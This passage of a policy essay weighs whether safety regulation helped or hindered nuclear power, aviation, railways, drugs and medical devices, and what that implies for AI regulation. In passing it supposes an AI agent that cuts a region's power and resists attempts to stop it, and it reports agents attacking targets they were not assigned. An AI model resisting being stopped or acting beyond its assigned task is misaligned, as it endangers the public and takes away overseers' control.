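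Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that more than half of the rise in American nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as supervising labour, rather than from the reactor's hardware. For the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, they attribute nearly 70% of the increase to less efficient construction and the rest to changes in design and materials, only some of which regulators had required. But inefficiency can also reflect regulation, because workers who stand idle waiting for an inspector count as inefficient. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, from the free-market think tank AEI, calls the high costs a policy choice, since some countries avoided them. South Korea's costs fell over several decades.

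Of the changes that followed the accident, the shift in public opinion best fits the warning about AI. In polls, roughly 60% of Americans favoured new plants before the accident, and opinion was evenly split just after it. But utilities had stopped ordering plants while most people still approved of them. Koomey and Hultman conclude that the other causes together mattered more than the accident, and the timing of reactor orders supports this. The industry was already struggling when the accident happened. The accident probably led utilities to cancel some reactors they would otherwise have completed, and it gave investors another reason to stay away in the years that followed.

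### Chernobyl

Chernobyl did more damage to nuclear power worldwide. The Guardian's *Has the Chernobyl disaster affected the number of nuclear plants built?* (2016) counts 409 reactors that opened in the 32 years before the accident and 194 in the three decades after. Italians voted to end nuclear power in a 1987 referendum. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers Italy the most direct case of an accident making nuclear energy politically impossible.

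In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary study of 34 countries, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) find that after Chernobyl the annual increase in operating reactors dropped by roughly one per country in democracies and by at most 0.3 in other countries. They then looked for who had benefited. Donations from fossil-fuel companies to members of the US Congress were associated with more votes against nuclear power only after Chernobyl, particularly on bills that passed or failed narrowly. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to attack nuclear power in speeches, although they spoke no more than others about public safety in general.

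So the accident gave the industry's existing opponents a better argument. AI also has commercial rivals and organised critics who want restrictions for their own reasons, and an accident could help them get rules passed that have little to do with its cause.

The study is less convincing on the size of the damage. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the missing reactors led to the loss of 318 million years of life through air pollution, including 141 million in the United States. However, they count operating reactors, and a reactor that opened in 1986 had been planned since the early 1970s. They also write that the number of American reactors stopped growing after Chernobyl, but official figures show it rising from 101 at the end of 1986 to 112 in 1990. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) took the study as evidence that Chernobyl ended construction in the United States, but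 nobody there had ordered a reactor in the eight years before the accident.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and knocked out the generators that powered its cooling. Three reactors melted down. Every government was responding to the same accident, so differences in their responses reflect differences between the countries.

After the Fukushima accident, Japan suspended all 54 of its reactors. Germany closed eight of its 17 within months and promised to close the rest by 2022, but it had already decided in 2000 to leave nuclear power and had reversed that decision only shortly before the accident. China kept building reactors. In the United States, the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Why Some Nations Choose Nuclear Power* attributes a stalled revival partly to Fukushima and partly to cheap natural gas. *In the Shadow of Tomioka* (2014)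 reports that 547 reactors were proposed, planned or under construction worldwide before the accident and 558 a year later. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Inertia* (2011), written weeks after the accident, had warned that it might be premature to expect a large global decline.

Countries with few alternatives to nuclear power were the most willing to continue with it. France, which has little coal or gas, kept building reactors after Three Mile Island. GZERO Media (2026) reports that dozens of countries were turning to nuclear power by 2026 because the conflict between Iran and the United States had cut off a fifth of the world's oil and gas. An industry can evidently regain its social licence when people need its product badly enough, though nuclear power took decades to do so.

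Fukushima also shows why companies underinvest in protecting a shared reputation. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake and met waves of similar height, but it stood on higher ground behind a 14.7-metre sea wall, compared with 5.7 metres at Fukushima. It shut down safely, and local people sheltered there. Yet Onagawa closed along with every other Japanese plant and did not restart until 2024, so its owner lost business despite having paid for safety. Waymo avoided this after Cruise's accident because a regulator could suspend Cruise and let Waymo keep operating.

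### Opposite lessons from the same history

Safety advocates blame the accidents for stalling nuclear power, and conclude that AI companies should prevent accidents of their own. In a March 2025 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former adviser on AI, used the example of railways to argue that safety rules help a technology spread. Klein objected that it was fear and regulation that held back nuclear power. If Klein is right, dwelling on the dangers of AI could cause the stagnation that safety advocates say they want to avoid.

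The physical facts of Three Mile Island support Klein. People living within 16 kilometres received an average radiation dose of about 0.08 millisieverts, a small fraction of a year's natural background radiation, and researchers have found no illness attributable to it. Almost all of the harm outside the plant came from the reaction to the accident. Such reactions could be drastic in democracies without strong reasons to persist with nuclear power, such as Italy.

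A safety advocate can reply that engineers have some control over whether reactors melt down, but nobody controls how frightened the public will be. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* reports that the company rushed the reactor into service on the last day of 1978 to keep a $40 million tax break. The clean-up cost about $1 billion. A slower start might not have prevented the accident, but losing the tax break would have been worthwhile if the delay cut the chance of the accident by at least four percentage points.

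The cost data are a problem for both sides. The collapse came before the accident, so advocates can't blame the accident for it. Klein's reading fits that timing better, since regulation was tightening throughout the 1970s, but it depends on regulation having caused most of the rise in costs, which Eash-Gates and colleagues make doubtful. Utilities had also run out of reasons to buy reactors, and neither account gives that enough weight.

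### Accidents as warning shots

Some people who worry about AI draw a third lesson from Three Mile Island. They call the accident a "warning shot", meaning one that does visible but limited damage and so persuades people to prevent a worse one. Many of them doubt that politicians will act on abstract arguments about catastrophic risk, and expect serious rules only after something has gone wrong.

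American nuclear operators learned from Three Mile Island. Within the year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors visit every plant and report its failings to the company's managers. Reactors also became more productive, generating 58% of what they could have produced running all year at full power in 1979 and 88% in 2003, though competition in electricity markets explains some of the gain. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, find that costly accidents have become rarer per reactor around the world since the 1970s, but that Fukushima alone did nearly 60% of the damage of all 174 accidents in their records since 1946.

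Both accidents followed warnings that went unheeded. About 18 months before Three Mile Island, the same type of valve failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Engineers asked for a notice to go to all similar plants, but the request got lost in the bureaucracy. Soviet officials allegedly kept quiet about a 1975 accident near Leningrad that resembled Chernobyl. Soviet engineers had also known since 1983 about a control-rod flaw that helped cause the Chernobyl explosion. These cases are good evidence for a central register of AI incidents, the most practical of Just Security's proposals, and better evidence for it than the 72% figure.

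A warning shot may also produce bad rules. Makarin and colleagues note that because fewer new reactors were built, democracies kept old ones running past their planned retirement, and that old reactors have more accidents. If a frightened legislature makes it very hard to release new AI models, companies may keep selling older ones with known faults. People can also forget the lesson of an accident. In *Why Is the US So Anxious to Unlearn the Lessons of the Chernobyl Disaster?*, the Union of Concerned Scientists complains that American officials are now loosening reactor oversight and approving new designs at record speed.

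### What kind of AI accident would count

Three Mile Island suggests that an AI accident could provoke a backlash without killing anyone. The psychologist Paul Slovic found in the 1980s that people rated nuclear power as both dreaded and unknown, and that their judgments differed sharply from experts'. An AI agent that shut down a region's electricity and resisted attempts to stop it would alarm people in the same way. A gradual rise in fraud might alarm them less, even if it cost more.

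For an accident to cause a backlash, people also have to know that AI was responsible. Sweden detected Chernobyl's radiation within days and traced it to the Soviet Union. If a terrorist used a chatbot to design a pathogen, investigators might never learn of the chatbot's role, so the worst misuse of AI could leave the industry's reputation intact. The backlash argument therefore gives companies a stronger reason to prevent conspicuous accidents than to prevent the most lethal ones. In 2026, OpenAI agents attacked targets they hadn't been assigned. So far the episode looks more like Davis-Besse than Three Mile Island, since the agents did little damage but the same fault could be much more serious in another setting.

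An accident might also delay AI for less time than it would delay a reactor programme. A new safety rule could add years to a half-built power station, while an AI company can often retrain or restrict a model in months. But although a government can reliably close a reactor, it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so it may respond to an accident by restricting models before anyone releases them.

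### A backlash without a meltdown

Americans have turned against AI even without a disaster, as Quinnipiac's 2026 poll showed. Smaller harms have also led to some AI rules. California passed a law on companion chatbots in 2025 after several families blamed chatbots for the suicides of their teenage children.

This weakens the warning in one respect. If people dislike AI because they fear for their jobs or their children, preventing a catastrophe won't win them over, and filtering out requests for pathogens doesn't address their complaint. Safety work can still prevent a further collapse in support. But with public opinion already this low, an accident might matter less because it lowered opinion further than because it gave politicians an occasion to act on views voters already held.

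The comparison with nuclear power also suggests that unpopularity alone won't stall AI. Nuclear power had majority support in 1975 but almost no orders, while AI polls poorly and its use is growing rapidly. Utilities in the 1970s had more electricity than they could sell, whereas AI companies' customers keep asking for more. An accident now would hit AI at a stage like nuclear power's around 1970, when reactors still had plenty of buyers. It would be much more like Three Mile Island if it came after companies had built more data centres than they could fill and investors were already looking for a reason to stop investing.

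## Did safety rules help commercial aviation grow?

Safety advocates who cite nuclear power as a warning usually offer aviation as the model. Flying began as a dangerous stunt and became extremely safe and very common under some of the strictest rules in any industry. American airlines carried about 2.7 million passengers a day in 2025, according to *Industry Review* (2026) by A4A, their trade association. Murdick and Vogel (2025), in *AI needs the equivalent of the ‘black box’ in aviation*, write that airlines found safety to be "a business imperative", and that AI companies which record and study their failures will build better products. Murdick ran a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, and Vogel ran a non-profit that advises companies on AI.

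Flying became both safer and more popular, but the advocates also need to show that the safety rules caused part of the growth.

### The airlines asked for rules

The Air Commerce Act of May 1926 was the first federal law on aviation safety in the United States. The public was sceptical of flying at the time, as the Coolidge Foundation notes, and insurers had already begun paying for private inspections of aircraft and pilots. Congress passed the Act at the urging of the aviation industry, whose leaders thought aeroplanes would never reach their full commercial potential unless the government raised safety standards, according to the FAA's *A Brief History of the Federal Aviation Administration*.

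The first federal rules were mild. Pilots, mechanics and aircraft needed licences, but anyone who applied by the spring of 1927 could keep flying until July while officials considered the application. The penalty for not applying was $500. The government also built much of what the airlines needed. By January 1929 it had lit the whole air route across the country with beacons, according to *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, the FAA's account of the first federal regulator.

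The airlines also received public money. Van der Linden (2002), in *Airlines and Air Mail*, argues that the federal government largely created American commercial aviation, because investors formed airlines to win lucrative mail contracts. Time's *Aeronautics*, a report from about 1930, warned that no passenger line could expect to make money without a mail contract. Passenger numbers rose from under 50,000 in 1927 to 1.1 million in 1937, and mail contracts probably contributed more to that growth than pilot licensing did.

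The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 set up a new authority to oversee safety and control fares and routes. The economist John Kay writes in *How the skies proved the limits of regulation* that regulators began to supervise the business as well as the aircraft because well-run, profitable airlines seemed more likely to maintain their planes. By the 1970s, he writes, a new airline could hardly enter the market, and industry leaders were meeting to discuss which sandwich fillings to permit. Accelerationists expect AI safety rules to end up protecting the biggest companies in the same way. There were early signs of this in aviation. MacCracken left his post as regulator in 1929, and in 1930 he chaired meetings at which the Post Office gave most of the mail contracts to three large companies, the forerunners of United, American and TWA.

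### Learning from crashes

In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. Two years later, with jets about to enter service, Congress put safety rules and air traffic control under a single agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In 1967 it moved crash investigation to a separate National Transportation Safety Board, which became fully independent in 1975. The separation matters because an agency that both sets safety rules and investigates crashes has a reason to blame the pilot instead of the rules.

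Airlines were still bad at sharing information about near misses. In December 1974 a TWA flight descended too early while approaching Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn TWA's. The government then set up a confidential reporting system, run by NASA, that lets anyone in aviation admit a mistake without being punished for it.

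Government, airlines, manufacturers and unions founded the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997. The aviation researcher Higgins explains in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* that its members agreed that airlines would not compete on safety and would share their data. Analysts now study flight recorder data from ordinary flights as well as from crashes, so they can notice that planes are approaching a particular runway too fast before one crashes there.

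The team aimed to cut the American fatality rate by 80% in ten years and reported a cut of 83%. Some of that was probably luck, because the team started after several unusually deadly years. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* lists 787 deaths on American carriers from 1994 to 1996, compared with 123 from 1990 to 1993. Over whole decades, fatal accidents per departure roughly halved between the 1990s and the 2000s, but this was no faster than the improvement in the 1970s.

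### Passengers and accidents by decade

The Census Bureau's *Transportation Indicators for Motor Vehicles and Airlines* gives yearly figures for scheduled airlines. These fluctuate from year to year, so the table shows the average for each decade.

| Decade | Passengers a year (millions) | Fatal accidents per million departures | Fare per mile (cents, 1978 prices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 39 | 2.2 | 13.9 |
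| 1960s | 106 | 1.7 | 12.1 |
| 1970s | 220 | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| 1980s | 370 | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| 1990s | 538 | 0.4 | 5.6 |

Traffic grew about 14-fold while the accident rate fell by four fifths, but the timing of the two changes did not match closely. Between the 1950s and the 1960s, the number of passengers nearly tripled while the accident rate fell by only about a fifth. In the 1970s, the accident rate halved, but traffic grew more slowly than before.

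The contrast with the present is even larger. In *Divided by Design*, a history thesis at Drew University, Woolard (2026) counts 2,075 deaths among about a billion passengers in the 1960s, and 14 among more than eight billion from 2015 to 2024. Her count stops just before January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people. She argues that separating the FAA from the crash investigators was necessary for this improvement. She thinks technology alone can't explain it, because early jets still crashed often, and new equipment makes everyone safer only if a regulator requires everyone to install it.

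Her evidence is a correlation, as she acknowledges, and other explanations also fit the dates. Jets replaced piston-engined airliners during the 1960s, and jet engines are much more reliable. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement*, the worldwide risk of dying on a scheduled flight fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, falling in each period between. A single American reform is unlikely to have produced such a steady worldwide decline. A more plausible explanation is that aircraft improved and regulators in many countries learned from one another's crashes.

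### Incomes, engines and fares

Even if the rules made flying safer, people may have flown more for other reasons. Real income per person in the United States roughly tripled between 1950 and 2000, while the real fare per mile fell by two thirds. Economists' usual estimates for air travel are consistent with people flying 1.5% more for each 1% rise in income and twice as much when fares halve. At those rates, flights per person would have risen about 16-fold, compared with the actual rise of about 19-fold.

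That leaves only a small part of the growth for safety to explain. But the estimate is rough, and it may already include some of the effect of safety, because economists measured these responses in decades when flying was becoming safer as well as cheaper.

In the Census Bureau's figures, real air fares fell by a little over 2% a year both from 1950 to 1978 and from 1978 to 2000. Many people credit the cheaper fares to the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which phased out federal control of fares and routes but left safety rules in place. Jets account for much of the fall before 1978. Competition may have kept fares falling after airlines had made the easy savings from new engines.

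Deregulation also tests Kay's complaint about supervision. He is right that planes continued to get safer after 1978, but *Airline Safety* (1989) concludes that they would probably have improved even faster without deregulation. In 1979–86, the risk of death per flight on the new jet airlines, as a group, was 12 times that on the established ones. Most of the new airlines had never had a fatal crash, so that ratio depends on a few accidents. If it is right, keeping new competitors out made flying somewhat safer but raised fares. Congress was willing to give up that added safety, and repealing the rules that limited competition did more for growth after 1978 than any rule that remained.

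Even so, safety was arguably essential to the industry's size. About 2,000 passengers would die each year if today's traffic had the death rate of the 1960s. American airlines operate 28,000 flights a day, which at that decade's accident rate would produce a fatal accident about every three weeks. It is hard to believe that 2.7 million people a day would board planes with that record, or that Congress would allow it. Nobody can test this, because the industry became safer as it grew.

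### What passengers do after a crash

If safety drives demand, passengers should stay away from airlines and aircraft that crash. Economists have looked for this and found surprisingly little.

In May 1979 an engine tore loose from a DC-10 as it took off from Chicago, and the crash killed 273 people. The FAA grounded every American DC-10 for more than five weeks, amid heavy press coverage of the plane's faults. In *After the Crash*, Arnold Barnett and Anthony LoFaso (1983) found little sign that travellers avoided the DC-10 once it was flying again.

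In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988), Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman studied fatal airline accidents from 1960 to 1985. An airline's shares lost about 1% of their value on average after a crash. Before deregulation, accidents had little or no effect on how many people flew with the airline, and there was only weak evidence of a stronger reaction after deregulation.

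These results count against the idea that customers will reward a safer company. If an airline worth $1 billion loses 1% of its value after a crash, it loses $10 million, the official value of one life, but a crash can kill hundreds. Insurance pays for much of the airline's other crash costs. On these numbers, an airline that cared only about its share price would spend far too little on preventing crashes. Robert Crandall, the head of American Airlines, told a federal commission in 1988 that competition could not be relied on to produce safety and that the FAA needed more money and staff.

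The market's weak response to crashes is a good reason to regulate in order to save lives, but it doesn't show that regulation helps the industry grow. The advocates' best answer is that passengers came back to the DC-10 because they trusted the FAA to have fixed it. If so, a regulator that can ground a plane limits a general fear of flying to a brief problem with one model, and the studies are measuring how well that works. But the studies can't distinguish this from the possibility that most travellers never knew or cared which plane they were on.

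### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to do part of the checking on its behalf. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. The plane had new software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing played down how powerful the software was, and most pilots didn't know it existed. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

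China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash. The FAA followed two days later, after most of the world's other regulators, and kept the plane grounded for 20 months. Boeing put its costs at about $20 billion. In 2021 it also agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA.

The safety failure barely affected the industry as a whole. American carriers flew 927 million passengers in 2019, the most in half a century of records, according to IndexMundi's *United States*, which reproduces United Nations data. One manufacturer paid heavily for the failure, and its customers kept flying, mostly on other planes. As with Cruise and Waymo, regulators limited the damage to the firm responsible. But they did so only after two crashes, and the FAA's approval had been a weaker guarantee of safety than passengers assumed, which in the lemons model corresponds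 to an unsafe product passing the test.

### An FAA for AI

The best-known proposal to copy this system comes from Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026. He compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if somebody designs or uses them badly. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a certain threshold of computing power for four dangers:

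- attacks on computer systems
- help with biological weapons
- loss of human control
- automated research that could speed up the other three

The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, but only because of those four risks, and with safeguards against political favouritism. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly. Congress has not yet passed such a law.

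Limiting the power to four risks answers part of Kay's objection. A regulator that may consider only pathogens, cyberattacks, control and automated research has no obvious way to set prices or choose which companies may compete. In the same essay, Amodei wants lighter rules for what AI produces. He writes that drug regulators typically take seven to eight years over a new medicine and should prepare to accept computer simulations in place of some slow experiments. His proposal is growth-based in a fairly exact sense, because it combines strict rules for models with lighter rules for what they produce.

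The 737 MAX is relevant to who should test AI systems. Amodei would accept either a government agency or private firms that the government licenses and inspects. Private testers would at least not work for the developer, unlike the Boeing employees who did certification work on the MAX. But they might depend on developers for repeat business, and they would certainly depend on them for information. The FAA's check on the MAX failed because it relied on Boeing for information in the same way.

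Time is a harder problem, because the FAA often needs five years or more to certify a new type of airliner, while AI companies release new models every few months. If an accident would set AI back by ten years, a review that delayed all frontier models by one month would have to cut the risk of the accident by a little under one percentage point to be worthwhile. A quick test for four dangers could plausibly do that, but anything like full airliner certification almost certainly could not.

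An AI regulator would also protect different people than the FAA does. The FAA mostly protects passengers, who are the airlines' customers, so its work plausibly supports demand. Amodei's tests, like pathogen filters, would mainly protect people who aren't the AI companies' customers, so they may be worth having but are unlikely to attract many subscribers.

### LeCun's turbojet argument

Yann LeCun draws the opposite lesson from aviation. In May 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he dismissed calls to work urgently on controlling AI smarter than people. He compared them to a demand in 1925 for ways to control aircraft that could carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. He argued that nobody could have made such planes safe before the turbojet existed. Long-haul jets became safe through decades of careful engineering, and he expected the same of AI.

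The history of the first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, supports his argument. The Comet began carrying passengers in 1952, and in early 1954 two of them broke up in the air within three months of each other. Investigators put a fuselage in a tank of water, pumped the pressure up and down to imitate thousands of flights, and found that the metal cabin cracked from fatigue much sooner than its designers had calculated. A safety committee in 1925 could not have foreseen this. Boeing and Douglas learned from the Comet's failures, and their jets took most of the market.

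Advocates can reply that the Comet's engineers learned from two crashes that killed 56 people, and that this method is unacceptable if the first serious AI failure could kill millions. They can also say that institutions can be created before a technology arrives. Congress passed the law creating the FAA in August 1958, two months before American airlines began flying jets across the Atlantic, partly because jets were coming. Congress didn't know how jets would fail, but it gave the FAA the authority and staff to find out.

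Later events have also weakened LeCun's argument about timing. In 2024 he said that nobody had even the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. Amodei reports that by mid-2026 AI models were writing most of the code at the major AI companies, and that one of Anthropic's models had shown a real ability to threaten computer security. If LeCun's principle is that safety engineering should start when the technology exists, then it should start now.

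Amodei accepts a version of the principle. In 2023 and 2024 he thought binding rules were premature, because nobody knew what form the risks would take and a law might require useless paperwork while missing the real dangers. He preferred to start by making companies disclose their tests and incidents. The two men disagree more about how soon the machine would arrive than about whether engineers can make a machine safe before it exists.

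### Why airlines don't advertise safety

Airlines learned long ago to keep the word "safety" out of their advertisements because it reminds people of crashes, Gioino (2026) argues in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, published in Fortune in August 2026. By the 1930s, according to the historian Richard Popp, airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s by advertising its security, and in December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Gioino thinks Amodei is making the same mistake, because he implies that AI is dangerous whenever he calls Anthropic the safe company.

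Amodei rejects the view that AI needs "better marketing". He writes that people worry about AI because the risks are real, and that a company leader has a duty to be open about them.

Gioino's argument is plausible as advice on advertising, though the Pan Am story is weak support for it, because the bombing would have ruined the airline's reputation for security even without the campaign. As advice on policy, the argument omits that airlines asked Congress for a regulator while keeping quiet about safety in public. Passengers could stop thinking about crashes partly because it was the regulator's job to think about them. An AI company that kept quiet about safety without also seeking regulation would be asking for trust without giving anyone a way to check whether it deserved it.

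The airlines' example fits less well with Amodei's hope of a "race to the top". Anthropic has used its reputation for safety to win corporate customers, whereas airlines agreed in 1997 not to compete on safety, so that each would have a reason to tell the others about its mistakes. A company that sells itself as the safest has a reason to keep its best methods and worst incidents secret. Higgins proposes an AI body like the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, with a button on every chatbot for reporting bad results to the developer and a shared database.

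### Crashes that an industry can survive

Higgins counts more than 89,000 aircraft accidents since 1903, which have killed about 185,000 people. Nearly all were small enough for the industry to keep operating the next day, and most left wreckage in one place for investigators to examine. Aviation became safe by studying these failures one at a time. Even the worst accidents did not threaten people on the other side of the world, and a regulator could ground every aircraft of the same type while engineers looked for the cause.

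Some AI failures, like aviation accidents, do limited harm, and developers can learn from them. Examples are a hospital tool that misses sepsis or an agent that attacks the wrong computer. There will be plenty of these cases to collect, and aviation's incident databases and independent investigators are obvious practices to copy for them. But copies of one AI model may be running in millions of places with the same flaw, so many failures may happen at once.

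After an engineered pandemic or a loss of human control, the AI industry, and perhaps everyone, would be unable to learn from what happened. Amodei concedes that the most powerful systems may soon be less like aeroplanes than like nuclear material that someone could make into a weapon, and that rules modelled on the FAA would then be too weak. Regulators would have to prevent the first such accident using only tests and near misses. Airline analysts can now do something close to that, but they learned which near misses mattered from seventy years of crashes.

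## What did safety rules do to other technology markets?

People often cite nuclear power and aviation, partly because each suits one side of the argument. Economists have also studied less famous markets where the rules changed on a known date or differed between countries, so the rules' effects are easier to see. In several of these markets, stricter rules reduced the number of new products.

Buchanan's railway example also needs checking. He told Klein that block signals, air brakes and common standards allowed American railways to grow in the nineteenth century, and that officials had presented the same history to President Biden. A block signal keeps a train out of a stretch of track until the train ahead has left it. An air brake lets the driver use compressed air to stop every car at once. Before air brakes, brakemen climbed along the roofs of moving cars and set each brake by hand.

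### Railways grew before the safety laws

American railways grew fastest before Congress passed the first Safety Appliance Act in 1893. Fishlow (1966), in *Productivity and Technological Change in the Railroad Sector, 1840–1910*, estimates that the railways' combined output of freight and passenger travel rose about 19-fold between 1859 and 1890, and about threefold in the next 20 years. Growth would probably have slowed anyway as the network filled in, so the law may have done no harm, but it can't have caused the earlier boom.

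Safer trains may well have won passengers. According to *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993), newspaper pictures of wrecks frightened many Americans into refusing to travel by rail. But the railways put air brakes on passenger trains before any federal law required them. By 1889 nearly all passenger trains had them, compared with fewer than 8% of freight cars, according to *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* (Usselman, 1984). Passenger train crashes killed customers and made the front page, while the victims on freight trains were mostly employees, who also had to step between the cars to couple them. In 1893 one trainman in nine was injured and one in 115 died.

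Fishlow measured the value of these devices by calculating how much more the railways would have spent to carry the traffic of 1910 with the technology of 1870.

| Improvement | Use by 1890 | Did federal law require it? | Saving in 1910 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel rails | 80% of track | No | $479 million |
| Stronger locomotives | Spreading gradually | No | $420 million |
| Larger freight cars | Spreading gradually | No | $329 million |
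| Air brakes and automatic couplers | Nearly all passenger cars, up to 10% of freight cars | Yes, from 1900 | $77 million |

Brakes and couplers account for about 6% of the total. They let trains go faster, but freight cars spent only about 16% of their time in trains, so the extra speed saved little. Fishlow concludes that managers were sensible to delay buying them.

His own figures leave room for doubt. He estimates that the safety equipment cost roughly $80 million extra, so a saving of $77 million in one year would have repaid it quickly, even after some allowance for upkeep and lighter traffic in the 1890s. Usselman, who read the managers' letters, thinks the managers did not know how much the brakes would save. The companies also had a coordination problem, because they constantly hauled one another's freight cars, and the brakes work only if an unbroken air pipe connects them to the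 engine. A railway that equipped its own cars would gain little until other companies did the same. A common rule could therefore have helped the companies as well as their workers.

In March 1893 the U.S. Congress passed *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, which gave the companies until 1898 to fit both devices. Officials later extended the deadline to 1900 because, according to the Federal Railroad Administration, the railways could not afford to take unequipped cars out of service during an economic depression. Injuries from coupling fell from 8,753 in 1893 to 3,116 in 1908, although the number of trainmen rose by more than half, so each trainman's risk of such an injury fell by 77%.

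Over two days in 1886, southern railways narrowed 13,000 miles of track so that trains from the rest of the country could use it. This was the most famous common standard of the period, and it had little to do with safety or law. Gross (2019) shows in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* that a price-fixing cartel organised the work. Freight moved from steamships to trains, but total shipments on the 52 routes he studied did not grow, and the cartel kept its prices the same.

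Block signals became compulsory much later. Federal officials recommended them in 1907 but admitted that the advantages were still theoretical. They did not issue a general order requiring the signals on fast lines until 1947, about 30 years after the network reached its greatest length. Buchanan's example is therefore better evidence that a safety rule can be cheap than that it makes an industry grow.

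### New drugs after 1962

From 1938, American drug companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but they could sell it after 60 days unless the agency objected. In 1962 Congress also required proof that the drug worked, gave the FDA control over trials on people, and ended automatic approval. Congress was reacting to thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept the drug off the American market under the old law.

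Companies introduced far fewer new drugs in the United States after the 1962 drug law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, count 233 new compounds in 1957–61, 93 in 1962–66 and 76 in 1967–71. The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known explanation in 1973. He used the demand for prescriptions and doctors' services before the law to estimate that companies would have introduced 41 new drugs a year without it. They introduced 16 a year, and he attributed the entire difference to the law.

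This method's weakness is that it attributes the effects of any other change after 1962 to the law. Grabowski and colleagues list several possibilities. Chemists may have used up the easiest discoveries in the 1950s, and better toxicology would have made testing more expensive under any rules. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Congress that companies would have tested fewer adventurous drugs even if "the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

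British drug companies can serve as a comparison because they faced the same science and the same scare under looser rules. Grabowski and his colleagues found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. By that comparison, the American law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, a large effect but much smaller than Peltzman's method implies. Lacy Glenn Thomas, one of those colleagues, found in a 1990 study that the burden fell mainly on small firms. Large firms lost little research productivity and gained sales as competitors dropped out.

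Defenders of the law reply that it kept out useless drugs. Peltzman found that hospitals and medical panels rated fewer than 10% of new drugs ineffective both before and after 1962. The FDA was much harsher in its review, and eventually rejected about 1,000 of some 3,400 products that companies had introduced under the old law. Many of those products were combinations or new versions of existing drugs, which Peltzman did not count.

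The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2010) reply with an argument closer to the growth-based one. They think strict approval can attract companies to a market because it gives patients and doctors the confidence to use new products. Average sales per new drug rose by 83% between 1957–61 and 1967–71. But companies may have stopped developing drugs with small markets, and there were so many fewer new drugs that their combined sales fell by about 40%. If approval increased confidence, the gain was too small to make up for the fall in the number of new drugs.

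### Testing medical devices

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. A Class III device, such as a new heart implant, usually needs clinical evidence. A Class II device usually needs only to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and most makers of Class I devices just register their factories. In a 2010 survey of 204 mostly young companies, the average cost of getting a device to market under FDA rules was about $75 million for Class III and $24 million for Class II.

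Ariel Stern (2017) found that the first high-risk medical device of its kind spent 7.2 months longer in FDA review than the next, or 34% more time. Stern estimated that this delay adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing such a device to market. The novelty of the technology made little difference, but reviews became much shorter once the FDA had published objective guidelines for that kind of device, so much of the delay seems to have come from uncertainty about what the agency wanted. Small companies were less likely to go first, probably because they could least afford the delay.

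Matthew Grennan and Robert Town (2020) asked how strict the tests should be. They studied coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open an artery of the heart. European regulators demanded much less evidence than the FDA, so European doctors had more stents to choose from and got them sooner, but they had to learn from experience which ones worked. Grennan and Town used this difference to estimate how much doctors and patients gain from better information and how much they lose from delay and fewer choices. They found that the American rules were close to the best balance and the European rules were too lax. A 2015 version of the study calculated that closer monitoring after stents went on sale could increase the total benefit by as much as 24%.

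This is among the best evidence that safety testing can increase the value of a market. It is also evidence that testing can go too far, because in the model the harm from delay eventually exceeds the benefit of further testing.

In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) compares types of established devices that the FDA moved into a lower regulatory class with similar types that stayed where they were. Moving a type from Class III to Class II increased patents and new devices by at least 140%, and the companies with the least experience of FDA review responded most. The number of companies entering the market for the first time rose by 600%.

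That last figure comes from a very low base, since an average of one new company per decade had entered each market before, and about seven did afterwards. The FDA made only 12 of these changes on its own initiative, and it chose devices it already considered relatively safe. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, Fiedler describes the safety results in an earlier draft as "somewhat noisy". The newer version still finds no clear change in serious accidents, though its preferred comparison suggests a possible increase in hospitalisations.

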